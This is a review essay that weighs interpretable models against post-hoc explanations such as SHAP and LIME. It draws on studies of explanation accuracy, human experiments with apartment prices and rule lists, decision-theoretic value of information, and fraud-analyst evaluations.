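The argument works best against explanations that imitate the black box, such as Arora and colleagues' linear imitation of a neural network. SHAP's problem is instead that it leaves out most of the model. It does not predict anything for new cases, so it makes little sense to call a SHAP diagram wrong 10% of the time.

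Rudin also argues that even a correct explanation can leave out so much that it is useless. Her example is a heat map of the areas a neural network relies on to classify a photo of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so it shows which parts of the photo the network uses but not how it uses them.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box. A hospital can test a model on thousands of past patients without any explanation, and good results are a reason to trust it with similar patients. They are a weaker reason when conditions change, because the model may have relied on something that no longer holds. Knowing what the model relies on matters more then, but an imperfect explanation can still help. Rudin herself says that the x-ray network's reliance on the word "portable"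 would have been noticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model".

Rudin's better argument is that a formula can predict a model's outputs accurately and still be wrong about how the model produced them. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS arrest scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a formula that includes race could reproduce quite well the scores of a model that uses only age and criminal history. She suggests calling such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

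Simple models have practical advantages too. A judge can see that a three-rule list ignores the seriousness of the current crime and take it into account separately. Simple models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. The three-rule list needs only three answers, while COMPAS needs 130 or more. If each COMPAS answer has a 1% chance of a typing error, at least 73% of the forms will contain an error.

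### How far the estimates can be off

Researchers can measure the error in a post-hoc explanation only if they know how the model really works, so an interpretable model is ideal. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) trained an EBM, the additive model with a readable curve for each feature, to identify people who had had a heart attack. The data came from a US health survey with 442,067 respondents.

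The EBM provides its own exact ranking of the features. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared this with the rankings from post-hoc methods using *Kendall's tau*. Tau is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 if half of the pairs disagree.

KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, reached a tau of 0.724 with 25 samples, which means it put 86% of pairs in the right order. With 500 samples it reached 0.870, or 94% of pairs. LIME stayed near 0.63, or 81% of pairs, regardless of sample count. Bin Tareaf and colleagues say that LIME misidentified roughly half of the ten most important features, but the overlap they report is about six out of ten.

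These figures don't measure the error in a single SHAP diagram, because the samples appear to be respondents whose predictions the researchers explained. A ranking based on 25 people would be rough even if every explanation were perfect. Some of the remaining disagreement may also come from different definitions of importance. SHAP splits the joint effect of two features between them, while the EBM keeps it as a separate term. LIME estimates how the output changes near each case rather than how much a feature contributes, so more samples may never remove this disagreement.

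TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for trees and forests, reached 0.884. But the researchers had to apply it to a different model, XGBoost, so some of the disagreement may come from real differences between XGBoost and the EBM. TreeSHAP's values for a single prediction can be exact, but they describe only part of the model.

Errors like these could matter to people, because participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment learned little from partly wrong explanations. However, the accuracy figures in that experiment are not comparable with Kendall's tau.

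*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can also deliberately build models that make both methods give misleading explanations. LIME and many versions of SHAP work by running a model on altered cases, some of which look unlike any real case. A developer can therefore build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats the artificial ones fairly, so that the explanation looks harmless. Researchers are working on defenses, such as the one in *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor who could read the model itself would see the discriminatory rule, if the company handed over the model it really uses.

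### What exactness is worth in practice

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tried to use the EBM's readability to make it detect heart attacks equally well in women and men. With a single cut-off for everyone, the EBM detected about 75% of heart attacks among women and 89% among men. Removing the terms that involved sex narrowed the gap to about 4 percentage points but did not close it, because other features contained much of the same information. When the researchers also adjusted the starting score for each sex, the gap fell to about 1 point.

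In this real example, people inspected a model, found the terms involved and edited them. But simply using a different cut-off for each sex worked about as well, and also worked for XGBoost, a black box. The main advantage of editing the EBM was that it left a clear record of the changes.

An exact display of a model is also useful only if people can understand it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM curves are often so jagged, and the maps for pairs of features so irregular, that experts cannot check them against what they know. Koike proposes a model made of simpler pieces, each a single smooth hill or valley over two features. The argument is plausible, but it rests on comparing the plots, and the paper did not test them with readers.

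### How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

The claim about accuracy is often true, but it depends on the data and on the interpretable model. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models by how likely each was to give a higher score to a random person who had had a heart attack than to a random person who had not. This probability was between 0.8395 and 0.8440 for all ten models, including 0.8430 for the EBM and 0.8405 for plain logistic regression. They had decided in advance that differences below 0.005 were too small to matter, and by this standard the EBM was equivalent to eight of the nine other models and slightly better than the ninth.

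The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier researchers had included diagnoses of angina or coronary heart disease and whether a person had had a chest scan, all of which can result from a heart attack. Removing these features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. This agrees with Rudin's experience in the New York project on electrical failures.

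Broader comparisons are less one-sided. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, researchers describe their own study of nearly 100 classification datasets. For almost 70% of them, an interpretable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* describes a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which black boxes were more accurate, but only by a limited margin.

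On other datasets, interpretable models do much worse than black boxes, especially linear models. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On three datasets, logistic regression came within 0.04 of XGBoost. On another, XGBoost scored 0.97, a decision tree 0.93 and logistic regression 0.36. Linear models do badly when the effect of one feature depends on another, unless someone adds terms for these combinations by hand.

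Koike found the same pattern in bike rental data. The typical error was 142 rentals for a linear model, 100 for an EBM with one curve per feature, and 49 for an EBM that also had terms for pairs of features. The pair terms halved the error, but they are the hardest part of an EBM to read. Koike's simpler model had an error of 66 with 15 components.

A school or hospital also has no single interpretable model it could choose by default. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best at predicting numbers, but the best method for predicting classes varied by dataset. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train, which supports Rudin's warning that good interpretable models take effort.

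*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten places on Erickson and colleagues' TabArena leaderboard all belong to networks trained in advance or to systems that automatically combine many models, none of which are interpretable. Two older networks of this kind had no real advantage over the EBM in the heart-attack study, perhaps because survey answers measure health too imprecisely to reveal many subtle patterns. The newest networks may have a larger lead over the EBM on cleaner data.

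Claims about comprehension and accuracy are often about different models. The interpretable models in Bell, Slack and Herm's experiments were trees and linear models. None of the experiments included the EBM, the interpretable model that competes best with black boxes on TabArena. Readers' results with small trees and the accuracy of EBMs therefore don't show that one model has both advantages.

### What remains of the case

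Experiments with people weaken the claim that an interpretable model is easier to understand whatever the task. People can follow a small tree fairly well, but many struggle to add up a formula, and people rate some explanations of black boxes higher than a tree. A school that wants its teachers to understand a model should test the display with them first, even if the model is a tree or formula.

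These experiments do not refute the argument for exactness, because it does not depend on most people understanding the model within a few minutes. It may be enough for one expert to understand it after a week, for example when a defendant challenges a risk score. The expert would still need access to the model. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it, but defendants cannot check the formula while it is secret, even if it is simple.

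## Why showing more of a model may not help

The designer of an interpretable model can show all its workings on the screen, but this may not help people, even if they can ignore the details they don't need. Many of the teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey found a formula confusing, and Hase and Bansal's students got no clear benefit from seeing four explanations at once. Neither study shows whether the amount of detail caused this, because the displays also differed in other ways.

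In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) kept the model's predictions the same and changed only how much of the model people saw. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

### The same prices with and without the formula

Five groups of participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and maintenance fee. Four groups also had help from a linear model, which used all eight features for two of the groups and only bathrooms and floor area for the other two. In each pair, one group saw the model's weights, and the other saw which features the model used but not how it combined them. The fifth group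 had no model.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues built the two formulas so that, after rounding to the nearest $100,000, they gave the same price for every apartment but one. Apart from that apartment, any difference between the groups must therefore come from the display. The "black box" was just as simple as the visible model, though participants could not have known this.

The published predictions imply that the two-feature formula was:

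price = −260,000 + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better than the other groups at guessing the price it would predict (t = −12.06, where values beyond about ±2 are unlikely to be chance). The weights of the eight-feature model did not help. The printed statistics imply that seeing the weights reduced the average error by about $74,000 with two features and increased it by about $20,000 with eight. The increase is only just significant (p ≈ 0.04), but the same calculation for the second experiment gives a clearer result (p ≈ 0.007).

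The second outcome was how closely people followed the model on the ten ordinary apartments, where they would have done better by copying it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the visible two-feature model more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, but found no significant difference (p = 0.5). However, those two models differ in both visibility and number of features. The paper's appendix separates the two effects, and its figures imply that people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the model's price than people who did not (p = 0.016).

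The experiment used the last two apartments to test whether people would correct a bad prediction. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives −260,000 + 1,050,000 + 726,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom the price would be $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small apartment.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw the model's weights corrected this mistaken price less than people who did not (p = 0.003). They had expected the opposite, because someone who can see that every bathroom adds $350,000 should find the mistake easier to spot. People who saw the two-feature formula gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost the same as the model's rounded price of $1.5 million.

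The difference was small. Judging from the test statistic, people who saw the weights stayed about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation, closer to the model's price. The invented apartment had no true price to compare with the estimates, but the other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000, while the models predicted $1.1 or $1.2 million. People who saw the weights made larger errors on it than people who did not (p < 0.001), and people with no model did best.

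### When the gap disappeared

New York prices might have confused people from elsewhere, so the second experiment used prices one-tenth as high. The main results were the same, and the gap between groups in correcting the model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment was larger, at about a third of a standard deviation.

In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. They then saw the model's prices and could revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used these revisions to measure *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves toward the model's price, as a share of the gap between that price and the person's first estimate. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a model price of $1.5 million and ends at $1.2 million has a weight of advice of 0.4.

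The planned comparison again found no significant difference in how closely people followed the model. But according to the appendix, people who saw the weights moved further toward the model's price than people who did not (p = 0.001), the reverse of the first experiment's result. Seeing the weights therefore had no consistent effect on how closely people followed the model. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment as well as everyone else did.

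The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and people no longer had to guess the price it would predict. For unusual apartments, half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and should be taken into account. The experiment reused the earlier three-bathroom apartment and added one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people who saw the weights correct the 726-square-foot apartment less? |
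|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guess of the model's price | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 4, warning | 403 | Warning about unusual apartments | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The pattern was the same for the 350-square-foot apartment. The warning also made people correct both prices more on average. A rough calculation from the printed statistics suggests that the warning shrank the gap for the 726-square-foot apartment (p ≈ 0.01). This calculation is needed because a significant gap in one group and a non-significant gap in another do not prove that the two gaps differ.

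### Why people missed the overpricing

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that two things were at work, information overload and anchoring.

Overload, meaning too many terms to process, is consistent with the results for guessing the model's price. People who saw eight weights had a lot of arithmetic to do, and one negative weight was confusing because it meant that extra rooms lowered the price. These people also estimated the ordinary apartments' sale prices least accurately, though the groups differed by at most $16,000, or about 1% of the average price.

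The number of weights shown does not explain why people failed to correct the model's price for the overpriced apartment. People who saw a formula with only two weights ended up closest to the model's price. If the amount of detail were the cause, people who saw eight weights should have done worst. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "overload" more narrowly, to mean that a busy display keeps people from noticing some of what is on it.

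*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one can see. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their final estimate. Those who saw the two-feature formula could work out that the model would predict about $1.5 million. Those who could not see the weights guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In the third experiment, the screen instead showed people's first estimate of the sale price, made before they saw the model.

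Anchoring may therefore help explain why the third experiment came out differently, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess the model's price, and the gap still appeared when people got no warning. Some people may have worked out the price in their heads anyway, but everyone saw the model's actual price, so they all had much the same anchor.

A better explanation for the fourth experiment is that the weights drew attention away from the apartment and toward the model. Someone checking a formula may treat "3 bathrooms" as a number to multiply rather than an odd fact about a small apartment. The gap disappeared in the third experiment, where people had to think about each apartment before seeing the model, and in the fourth when the warning pointed out the odd feature.

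This evidence is indirect, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not track where people looked or ask what they had noticed. The warning also told people to take the layout into account, and some may have read it as an instruction to disagree with the model. Seeing the weights may also have made the price more believable. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden, but there was no significant difference in the second.

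The weights may also have been poorly suited to the final question, which was what the apartment had sold for. They show how the model reaches its price, which is what people need to guess that price. To use them to estimate the sale price, people had to notice that the model adds $350,000 for a bathroom whatever the size of the apartment, and then compare this with what they knew about housing. One way to test this explanation would be to replace the weights with a note that two extra bathrooms account for $700,000 of the model's price.

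All of this evidence comes from members of the public judging apartments with a linear model. The results on correcting mistakes come from three unusual apartments, two of them invented, which the model overpriced for the same reason. People might react differently to a price that is too low, or to a mistake unrelated to a large weight.

### Which details take readers longest

Some details may be much harder to process than others, so the total amount of detail may be a poor guide to how difficult an explanation is. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* using lists of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand so they could vary one property at a time.

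The rules described the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They saw some facts about an alien, the rules and a recommendation, and said whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In one example, an alien counts as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and a later rule specifies what a "windy" alien likes to eat at the weekend. "Windy" is a new concept, and readers have to work out whether it applies to the alien before they can use the later rule.

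Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants also had to make a recommendation themselves and say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The table shows how many more seconds participants took to answer correctly with each change to the rules.

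| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: food | Narayanan and colleagues: medicine | Lage and colleagues: food | Lage and colleagues: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
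| One more repetition of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts added the most time per item in both studies, but the effect of length differed. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. In the earlier study, the eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds, about as much as four extra concepts. Repeating a condition made little difference in either study.

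People were faster when the conditions appeared in full wherever they applied than when a group of conditions was given a name, even though writing them out made the lines longer. This surprised the researchers, because naming a group should have made the rules easier. Grouping is supposed to help people get around the limit of about seven items that Rudin mentions, as when they remember nine letters as CIA, FBI and NSA.

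One reason may be that readers have to look at another line to find out what a named concept means. Every question also involved a new alien with new rules, so participants never had time to learn a name. A named risk factor might save time for doctors who use it every day.

The extra complexity mostly made people slower, not less accurate. Lage and colleagues found that no change to the rules significantly affected the share of correct answers. Narayanan and colleagues found a few small effects, not all in the expected direction. In the medical version, longer lists lowered accuracy slightly, but new concepts raised it, perhaps because they made people slow down and concentrate.

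These results probably understate the effect on accuracy. Both teams told people to put accuracy before speed, but a teacher with 30 pupils to assess in an hour may not have the extra 20 seconds. Both teams also excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving 452 of 600 people in the first study and 367 of 900 in the second. Those excluded probably included the people who would have made the most mistakes with complicated rules.

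Difficulty also depended on the task. Lage and colleagues' participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed fact than to make a recommendation, and they made more mistakes on those questions. A set of rules that is easy to apply to one case may therefore be hard to use when a parent or a loan applicant asks what would have changed the result.

### The case for fuller explanations

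An older study suggests that showing more can sometimes help. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too much, too little, or just right?*, varied two properties of a recommendation system's explanations. *Completeness* is how much of the system's workings an explanation covers, and *soundness* is how accurate it is about the parts it covers. More complete explanations, at least with certain kinds of information, gave people a more accurate idea of how the system worked. People also felt more strongly that these explanations were worth the effort of reading. Completeness mattered more than soundness, though people lost trust in the system when soundness was too low.

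This study was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence about the size of an effect than an experiment with thousands of people. But it does not really conflict with the apartment experiments. Kulesza and colleagues measured how well people understood the system, and in the apartment experiments too, people who saw the two-feature formula understood the model best. They did worse at a different task, noticing that the model was wrong about a particular apartment.

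How the details appear may matter as much as how many there are. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compared short and detailed explanations of a model's training data. People who saw all the details at once felt overloaded, and their critiques were not consistently better than those of people who saw only a summary. People who could open the details step by step took in much more than the summary contained, but reported about as much mental effort as people who saw only the summary.

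This supports Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' suggestion to hide a model's weights until someone asks for them, which they did not test themselves. They also suggested flagging unusual cases, which has some support from their fourth experiment, and asking people for their own estimate first, which has some support from their third. However, hiding the details could keep people from noticing a problem. People who saw only a summary found it comfortable, and someone who feels comfortable may never open the details that would reveal the problem.

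### What an ideal reasoner would gain

Decision theory can show whether a loss comes from the information itself or from how people use it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start with an ideal reasoner who knows how likely every outcome is given any piece of information, and who always chooses the action with the best expected result. If *a* is the action, *s* the true state of the world, *u(a, s)* the payoff and *V* the information, the best achievable expected result is:

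R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

The inner part is the expected payoff of the best action once the reasoner has seen V. The outer E averages this over the possible values of V. With no information, the reasoner has to choose one action for all cases, so R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]. The *value of information* is R(V) − R(∅).

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Suppose 40% of patients have the disease (the probabilities here are made up). Without more information, a biopsy is worth 0.4 on average, so the doctor does nothing and gets 0.5.

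Now suppose that half of all patients have a suspicious scan, and that 70% of them have the disease, compared with 10% of the others. The doctor does a biopsy after a suspicious scan, which is worth 0.7, and does nothing after a clear one, which is worth 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the scan has a value of 0.1.

An ideal reasoner can always ignore new information and act as before, so showing them more of a model could never make their decisions worse on average.

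It might not make them better either. Suppose the doctor already has the scan X and the model's prediction Ŷ, and now also gets an explanation Z that a computer calculated from those two. Once X and Ŷ are known, Z is fixed, so learning it cannot change the probability of disease. Guo and colleagues prove that the best achievable result therefore stays the same:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing if the reasoner already has all of the model's inputs, because an ideal reasoner knows the exact probability of disease for every possible scan. Real doctors don't know these probabilities, which is why they use models. Explanations of this kind can still help people decide, but the theorem implies that they do so by making up for a human limitation.

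In the apartment experiments, for example, the weights were the same for every apartment, so they contained no information about any particular one. The red warning depended only on the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, which were already on the screen. An ideal reasoner who had seen the apartment's features would learn nothing from either, yet the weights moved people toward the wrong price and the warning moved them away from it.

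The theorem does not apply in the same way to forward simulation, where people don't yet know the model's output and an explanation such as a SHAP diagram can reveal it. A formula's weights are also informative to someone who doesn't yet know the model.

Other work makes the same distinction between information and its use. The upper limit in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies regardless of how a person makes decisions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names three ways of falling short of that limit: misreading the information, giving it too much weight, and giving it too little.

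Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation can help. One perceives the facts imprecisely, like a doctor who cannot take in every detail of a scan, and an explanation may make the important part easier to see. The other has the right beliefs but does not always choose the best action, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help this person judge whether the model's prediction is right and decide whether to follow it. But someone who knows nothing about the subject or the model has no basis for judging the prediction, and gains only if the explanation more or less states the answer.

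Guo and colleagues also reanalyzed data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task they do badly without help. Highlighting the words that most influenced the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, with a margin of error of about 3 or 4 points.

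Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is genuine. The difference in benefit between random and real highlights could be due to chance, which suggests that much of the benefit may not have come from the explanation's content. Perhaps the highlights made people read more carefully or made them more willing to accept the model's prediction, which was usually right.

In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculated that most of these explanations added almost no useful information to what people's unaided judgments already reflected. They suggest that researchers first collect people's decisions without explanations, then choose the explanation that adds the most information to those decisions.

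This method can show that an explanation offers little useful information, but not that people will use the information in a better one. In a further test, Guo and colleagues asked an AI model to judge whether a language model had learned from toxic comments, using descriptions of the language model's internal features. An ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from more than three descriptions, but the AI judge kept improving up to five. A limited reader can therefore benefit from more detail than an ideal one needs, though the study did not test this with people.

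*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to draw attention to information people fail to use. For the three-bathroom apartment, that information was the layout, which a one-line warning pointed out. Showing the complete formula seems to have distracted people from it.

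## From understanding a model to deciding well with it

The people who best predicted the apartment model's prices often failed to correct its worst mistake, so an explanation that helps in a proxy task may not help with a real decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by using the same kinds of explanation in both.

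### The same explanations in two tasks

Participants looked at 24 photos of meals. For each one, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of the nutrients on the plate, and it was right for 18 of them. The AI's judgment was explained with four photos of meals it treated as similar for half of the meals, and with a list of the main ingredients it had recognized for the rest.

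In the proxy task, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision task, 102 people did not know the fat content and had to judge it themselves:

| Help | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| The AI's answer | 68% |
| The AI's answer and an explanation | 74% |

People were about equally accurate overall with either explanation, but when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar photos and 48% with the ingredient list (p = 0.01). The proxy task results had not shown this difference, which matters because people are asked to check an AI's answers in large part to catch its mistakes.

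Ratings were no better a guide to how well people decided with the AI. In the proxy task, 62% of people said they would prefer the AI that showed similar photos. In the decision task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, although people caught fewer of its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers suspect that the difference comes from attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's output, but they can judge a meal without reading the explanation. In a follow-up, 11 people thought aloud while they did the decision task, and eight preferred the similar photos, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them look more closely.

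The gain from 68% to 74% is less certain than it seems. Only 19 people saw the AI's answers without explanations, and the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as if each came from a different person. Someone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 75%.

### Judging whether an alert is right

An alert is a positive prediction that someone has to check, such as a payment that a bank's model flags as fraud. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019), Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy asked 102 students in a machine-learning course to check a random forest's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged ten alerts twice. They saw the model's confidence score both times, but a SHAP diagram only the second time.

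The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Unlike Bell and colleagues, Weerts and colleagues followed their non-significant result with an equivalence test, which showed that the difference was reliably smaller than 5 percentage points in either direction. The printed statistics imply a gain of about one point. SHAP also did not noticeably change the mental effort the students reported.

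This evidence of a negligible effect comes from only ten alerts, though. The students had also just answered each question without SHAP, and some may have stuck to their first answer.

A second experiment avoided that problem by having 57 people, mostly graduate students, see everything at once. They checked predictions about Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, and half of the predictions came with SHAP diagrams. Again there was no significant difference, but the estimate was so imprecise that SHAP could have halved the odds of a right answer or more than doubled them.

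The participants' written reasons show that they read the diagrams. For one pupil, 11 of 29 people who saw a large SHAP value for absences mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who saw no SHAP values. SHAP drew attention to features that people might have ignored, but this didn't make their answers noticeably more accurate. In the first experiment's written reports, the students most often cited the features, followed by the model's confidence score, which they could see without SHAP.

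### Reviewing payments for fraud

Students checking incomes have little at stake and no experience of the job. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with three professional fraud analysts on their normal task. An online retailer used a model, a type of random forest, to automatically approve safe payments and reject very risky ones, and the analysts reviewed the payments in between.

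They first reviewed 200 payments with no help from the model, then 200 with its risk score, and then 300 for each of three post-hoc explanations, shown with the score. One of the three was TreeInterpreter, an older method for explaining random forests. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

| Information | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
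| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The analysts were most accurate with the data alone. Adding the model's score seems to have lowered their accuracy by 11 points (p = 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant), and adding explanations seems to have recovered part of that loss. But none of the explanations changed accuracy significantly compared with either the score or the data alone.

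The score may have been of little use because the analysts only saw payments the model was unsure about. An explanation of such a score can show why the model was unsure, but the analyst still has to find out whether the payment is fraudulent. The gain in speed is also doubtful. The analysts worked through the stages in the same order, so they may have become faster because they got used to the task.

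In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with the same analysts and new payments, and made it more like the real job. They used the actual fraud rate of 15% instead of 50%, let analysts pass difficult payments to a senior colleague, and collected 500 reviews for each condition. They also added two control conditions with random and irrelevant explanations.

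The main change was to measure money instead of accuracy. At the real fraud rate, an analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time and catch no fraud. The new measure, *percent dollar regret*, is the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

PDR = Σ (cost of error × *v*) / Σ (1 + λ) × *v*

Here *v* is the value of a payment. The top sum covers all wrong decisions and the bottom sum covers all legitimate payments. λ is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the payment.

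The cost of blocking a legitimate payment is β + δλ, where β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer's future spending. The cost of approving a fraudulent payment is α, which includes fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Suppose β is 0.5, δ is 0.2, λ is 1 and α is 2 (these numbers are made up). Blocking a legitimate payment then costs 0.7 times its value, and approving a fraudulent one costs twice its value. An analyst who wrongly blocks three $20 payments loses the shop $42, while one who approves a single fraudulent $500 payment makes fewer mistakes but loses it $1,000.

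With this design, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanations improved the analysts' decisions. They call this drastically different from the earlier study's conclusion, which they describe as a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. That exaggerates the contrast, because Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain was not significant.

The follow-up is still the stronger study, since it measured what the retailer cares about and used larger samples. But it changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Both studies also depend on the same three people.

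### Choosing a model, or choosing between two answers

Sometimes people have to decide which model to use, rather than whether to accept one prediction. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two models that predicted Airbnb prices. One was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. Both would be used in New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

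Participants saw a bar chart of important features for each model. For some, the models were linear formulas fitted by ridge or lasso, and the bars came directly from the formulas. For others, SHAP generated the bars for a black box. A control group saw random bars. The data had either 19 numerical features or those 19 plus eight more, most of them categorical.

| Source of the bars | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
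|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge (linear) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso (linear) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP (black box) | 52.6% | 69.5% |

This is one of the few experiments to compare interpretable models with an explained black box on a decision. The ranking reversed when the features changed. Ridge did best with 19 features, but with 27 it did worst and SHAP did best. All of the explanations were the same kind of bar chart, so the experiment compared the information in the bars and did not test the experience of reading a formula.

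People who saw the random bars, which contained no information, still chose correctly 60% of the time with 27 features. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these people picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, a rule that would have been right for six of the ten listings. Without the control group, 60% might have looked like a benefit of explanations.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. Their 300 participants each made 50 decisions about either a person's income or whether a defendant would reoffend. They had no help, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with an Anchor rule (one of the methods Hase and Bansal tested). After each decision, they learned whether they were right.

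On the income task, where the AI was right 84% of the time, seeing its prediction made people more accurate. Adding the rule did not make them significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right 69% of the time and unaided people 64%, neither the prediction alone nor the prediction with the rule significantly changed people's accuracy.

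Few people did better than the AI. Ten of the 100 people who saw only its predictions did, and so did four of the 100 who also saw rules. Alufaisan and colleagues say the lack of a benefit is not due to too small a sample, but they had planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect. With 50 people in each group, they could easily have missed a gain of three or four points.

### Eight versions of SHAP and 3,735 decisions

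Choosing a better version of SHAP might help people make decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight versions, which differ in how they fill in absent features, using 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. Five of these people were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well.

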